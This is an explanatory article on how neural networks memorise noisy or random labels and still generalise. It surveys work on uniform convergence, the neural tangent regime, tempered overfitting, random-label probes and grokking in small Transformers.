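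A similar thing happens in a trained two-layer network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden ReLUs to tell apart inputs from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training input straight across to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. Around each training input, the boundary between the classes bulged far enough to take in both spheres. Near random new inputs, the bulges averaged out and the boundary ran between the spheres.

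Nagarajan and Kolter note that these examples do not rule out uniform guarantees for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The examples also concern guarantees that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, while a practical guarantee only has to keep test error from being much higher than training error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that one important family of these one-sided guarantees also fails in their examples.

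### The 2026 debate about deep learning theory

LawrenceC thinks the random-label experiments and the failure of uniform convergence together ended classical deep learning theory, meaning attempts to derive guarantees that explain how neural networks perform in practice. A successful explanation would have to depend much more closely on the data and the training algorithm, and it could not rely on the worst case over a class of functions. LawrenceC writes that nobody has found one yet.

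Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, but they have a different goal. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a theory describing important properties and statistics of training is emerging. LawrenceC was at first sceptical of the stronger versions of this claim, but softened that view in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* after reading more work on networks of infinite width or depth.

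Much of the disagreement is about whether a theory should give a guarantee for any data, which has to allow for unfavourable cases, or predict the actual test error for one kind of data. Calculations that make such predictions already exist for two-layer networks in the neural tangent regime.

### Test error around the point where a fit becomes possible

Montanari and Zhong found that the test error of the neural tangent model is highest near md = n, where an exact fit first becomes possible. Adding neurons beyond this point lowers the error, even though the model still fits every noisy label. Adding samples also lowers it.

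When several fits existed, the model used the one with the smallest weights. At md = n there is essentially only one exact fit, so the model has to use it even if its weights are huge and it varies wildly between samples. With more weights than samples there are many fits, and the one with the smallest weights is much smoother. In the running example, the peak for this model would be at 100 neurons.

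Their theory explains how a model can fit noise exactly and still predict well. If n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1) for a whole number k, and md is much larger than n, the model makes nearly the same predictions as a polynomial of degree k fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. The polynomial does not fit the noise, so the model fits it by adding sharp corrections at the training samples, which hardly affect its predictions elsewhere.

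For n between d and d², the polynomial is a linear function β·x chosen to minimise

(1/d) Σ (y_i − β·x_i)² + γ|β|², with γ = Var[ψ′(z)] / E[ψ′(z)]²,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. For ReLU, γ is 1. Nobody puts this penalty into the training procedure. It arises from the nonlinear parts of the activation, which give the model enough freedom to fit each sample separately.

Suppose, for example, that there are 20,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, and the labels are a linear function with variance 1 plus noise with variance 0.25. A very wide network in this regime fits every noisy label, but the formulas for the regime give a mean squared error of only about 0.014 against the true function on new inputs. If the labels are purely random +1s and −1s, the same network fits each training label exactly, but its outputs on new inputs are typically only about ±0.2.

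The model also cannot learn a degree-four term until n is well above d⁴, however many neurons it has. In the simulations, such a term accounted for a fifth of the target function's variance. The running example has n = d², which is on the border between two degrees, where the theorem does not apply.

### Memorising only the exceptions

The fewer labels are wrong, the less a network has to memorise. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove a precise version of this for deep networks of threshold neurons whose weights are each 0 or 1. A small "teacher" network generates the labels, and random errors flip a share ε of them. To fit n such labels, it is enough to combine the teacher with a second network that memorises the flips. For large n, this second network needs about

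n [−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

weights, which is the number of bits needed to record which labels are wrong. With 10,000 samples, that is 4,690 weights if 10% of the labels are wrong and 10,000 if they are entirely random.

Harel and colleagues use this count to bound the test error of the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped independently of the inputs, the network's predictions differ from about 2ε(1 − ε) of new noisy labels. For ε = 10%, this is 18%, compared with 10% for the teacher. The network's error on the teacher's correct labels is about ε. Memorising the flips therefore raises the error moderately, and the error reaches 50% only when the labels are entirely random. The result also holds for typical networks, whose weights are chosen at random from all those that fit the data, even if the networks are much larger than necessary.

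The theorem requires n to grow faster than d² log d, so it does not cover the running example. It also applies to networks that are not produced by gradient descent. But it does show that a network can fit noise perfectly without losing its ability to generalise, even if the training algorithm does nothing to improve generalisation.

### Fitting real labels compared with random ones

If memorising exceptions uses up a network's capacity, a network that generalises well should be able to fit more correctly labelled samples than randomly labelled ones. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues observed this in image classifiers. They measured the largest dataset each network could fit with random labels and with correct ones, and calculated the percentage increase. Networks with a larger increase had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks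 and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

Counting bits in the same way makes this result plausible. If a network can predict 90% of new binary labels, recording the exceptions takes 0.47 bits per sample instead of 1, so the same capacity is enough for about twice as many samples. In the experiments, convolutional networks fitted more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but fully connected networks did not.

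Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per parameter than fully connected ones, and they also generalised better. We would have expected them to generalise worse if we had judged them only by their ability to memorise.

Attri and Guth compared how networks of different widths fit correct and random labels. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the width needed to fit n randomly labelled photographs grew roughly as n^0.4. The exponent was between 0.2 and 0.4 for correct labels, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for images of random pixels. In networks with several wide layers, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so an exponent of 0.5 would mean a fixed number of samples per weight.

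The networks also needed less training to fit correct labels. For very large datasets, the extrapolated number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy would be about 10 with correct labels, 35 with random labels and 29 with random pixels.

Arpit and colleagues compared how networks learn from real and noisy data in *A closer look at memorization in deep networks* (2017). According to Attri and Guth, they found that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit noise. Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also cites their finding that larger networks fit both kinds of data faster, with a greater speedup on noisy data.

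### Same random labels, different predictions

Fitting a training set does not determine what a network predicts on other inputs. For any unseen photograph, the predictions of the 20 networks that Attri and Guth trained to memorise random labels were spread evenly over the ten classes, while networks trained on correct labels rarely disagreed with each other.

This rules out one simple explanation of memorisation, that a network gives each new image the label of the most similar training image by some fixed measure of similarity. If that were so, all 20 networks would have made the same predictions, because they had the same training images and labels.

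Attri and Guth's networks grew more confident on unseen photographs, whereas the outputs of Montanari and Zhong's neural tangent model stay close to zero away from the training samples. The results are hard to compare directly because Attri and Guth used convolutional networks and cross-entropy, which rewards ever larger outputs. But they suggest that the neural tangent model's near-zero outputs on unseen inputs do not carry over to all networks that memorise.

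### Random labels as a probe of ordinary training

Becker and colleagues used random labels to study networks trained on correct labels. They gave each ImageNet photograph an additional label, drawn at random from a set of 100,000. They then trained a separate linear layer, which they call a random-label head, to predict this label from the network's final features. Only the head learned from the random labels, so the rest of the network trained as usual.

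The head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training. It failed when given the features of an untrained network, so training the network must have made the photographs easier to tell apart. A head given features from the first of the network's twelve layers could predict almost none of the random labels, and accuracy rose in later layers.

Only the head can have stored the 70% of these labels it predicts correctly, because the network itself never received them. With 768 features and 100,000 possible labels, the head has about 77 million weights, while all the random labels together carry about 21 million bits. The accuracy shows how distinct the features of individual photographs are, which is related to memorisation but not the same.

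Becker and colleagues then trained the network to make the head fail. The effect on test accuracy depended on the data:

- On the full ImageNet dataset, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%.
- On CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed the same.
- On small subsets of ImageNet, suppressing memorisation did not help, although heads could predict more of the random labels there.
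- When some of the ImageNet labels were wrong, suppressing memorisation helped substantially.

Features specific to one photograph may be useful when the training set contains few similar examples, because a new photograph may resemble just that one. With plenty of examples, the same features mostly help the network fit outliers and wrong labels. Reshuffling the random labels in every pass removed the benefit on ImageNet, which supports the view that it came from reduced memorisation. However, suppressing memorisation at the last layer partly moved it to earlier layers, and suppressing it at every layer did not improve test accuracy.

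### When memorising comes before generalising

Some networks fit their training data long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye found that for grokking to occur, a network has to be large enough to memorise the training set and also has to memorise it faster than it can learn the general rule.

They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to divide numbers modulo a prime p, using half of all possible problems as training data. On random labels, these networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 problems, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to memorise, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store them all. Slightly smaller networks could already solve the task, so they must have found a more compact solution than a list of answers.

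Networks somewhat larger than this had room to memorise everything, but they still generalised without delay. To find out why, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size took to memorise a randomly labelled dataset of the same size. The time was close to

12 e^(11.1 f) passes through the data,

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the dataset takes up. At half capacity this is about 3,100 passes, and at a tenth it is 37. Larger networks therefore memorise much faster. They also learn the rule faster, but the gain is smaller, so beyond a certain size memorisation comes first.

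Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The formulas also implied that no network of any size would consistently show a delay for primes above about 168. This was roughly right. A few networks still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

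If a similar rule holds for image classifiers, it may explain why random labels slowed training so little in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. At the 2.4 bits per parameter that Liu measured for two-layer networks, the labels would have taken up only about 6% of the capacity of the 512 neurons in those experiments, and memorisation is nearly as fast as possible at that level.
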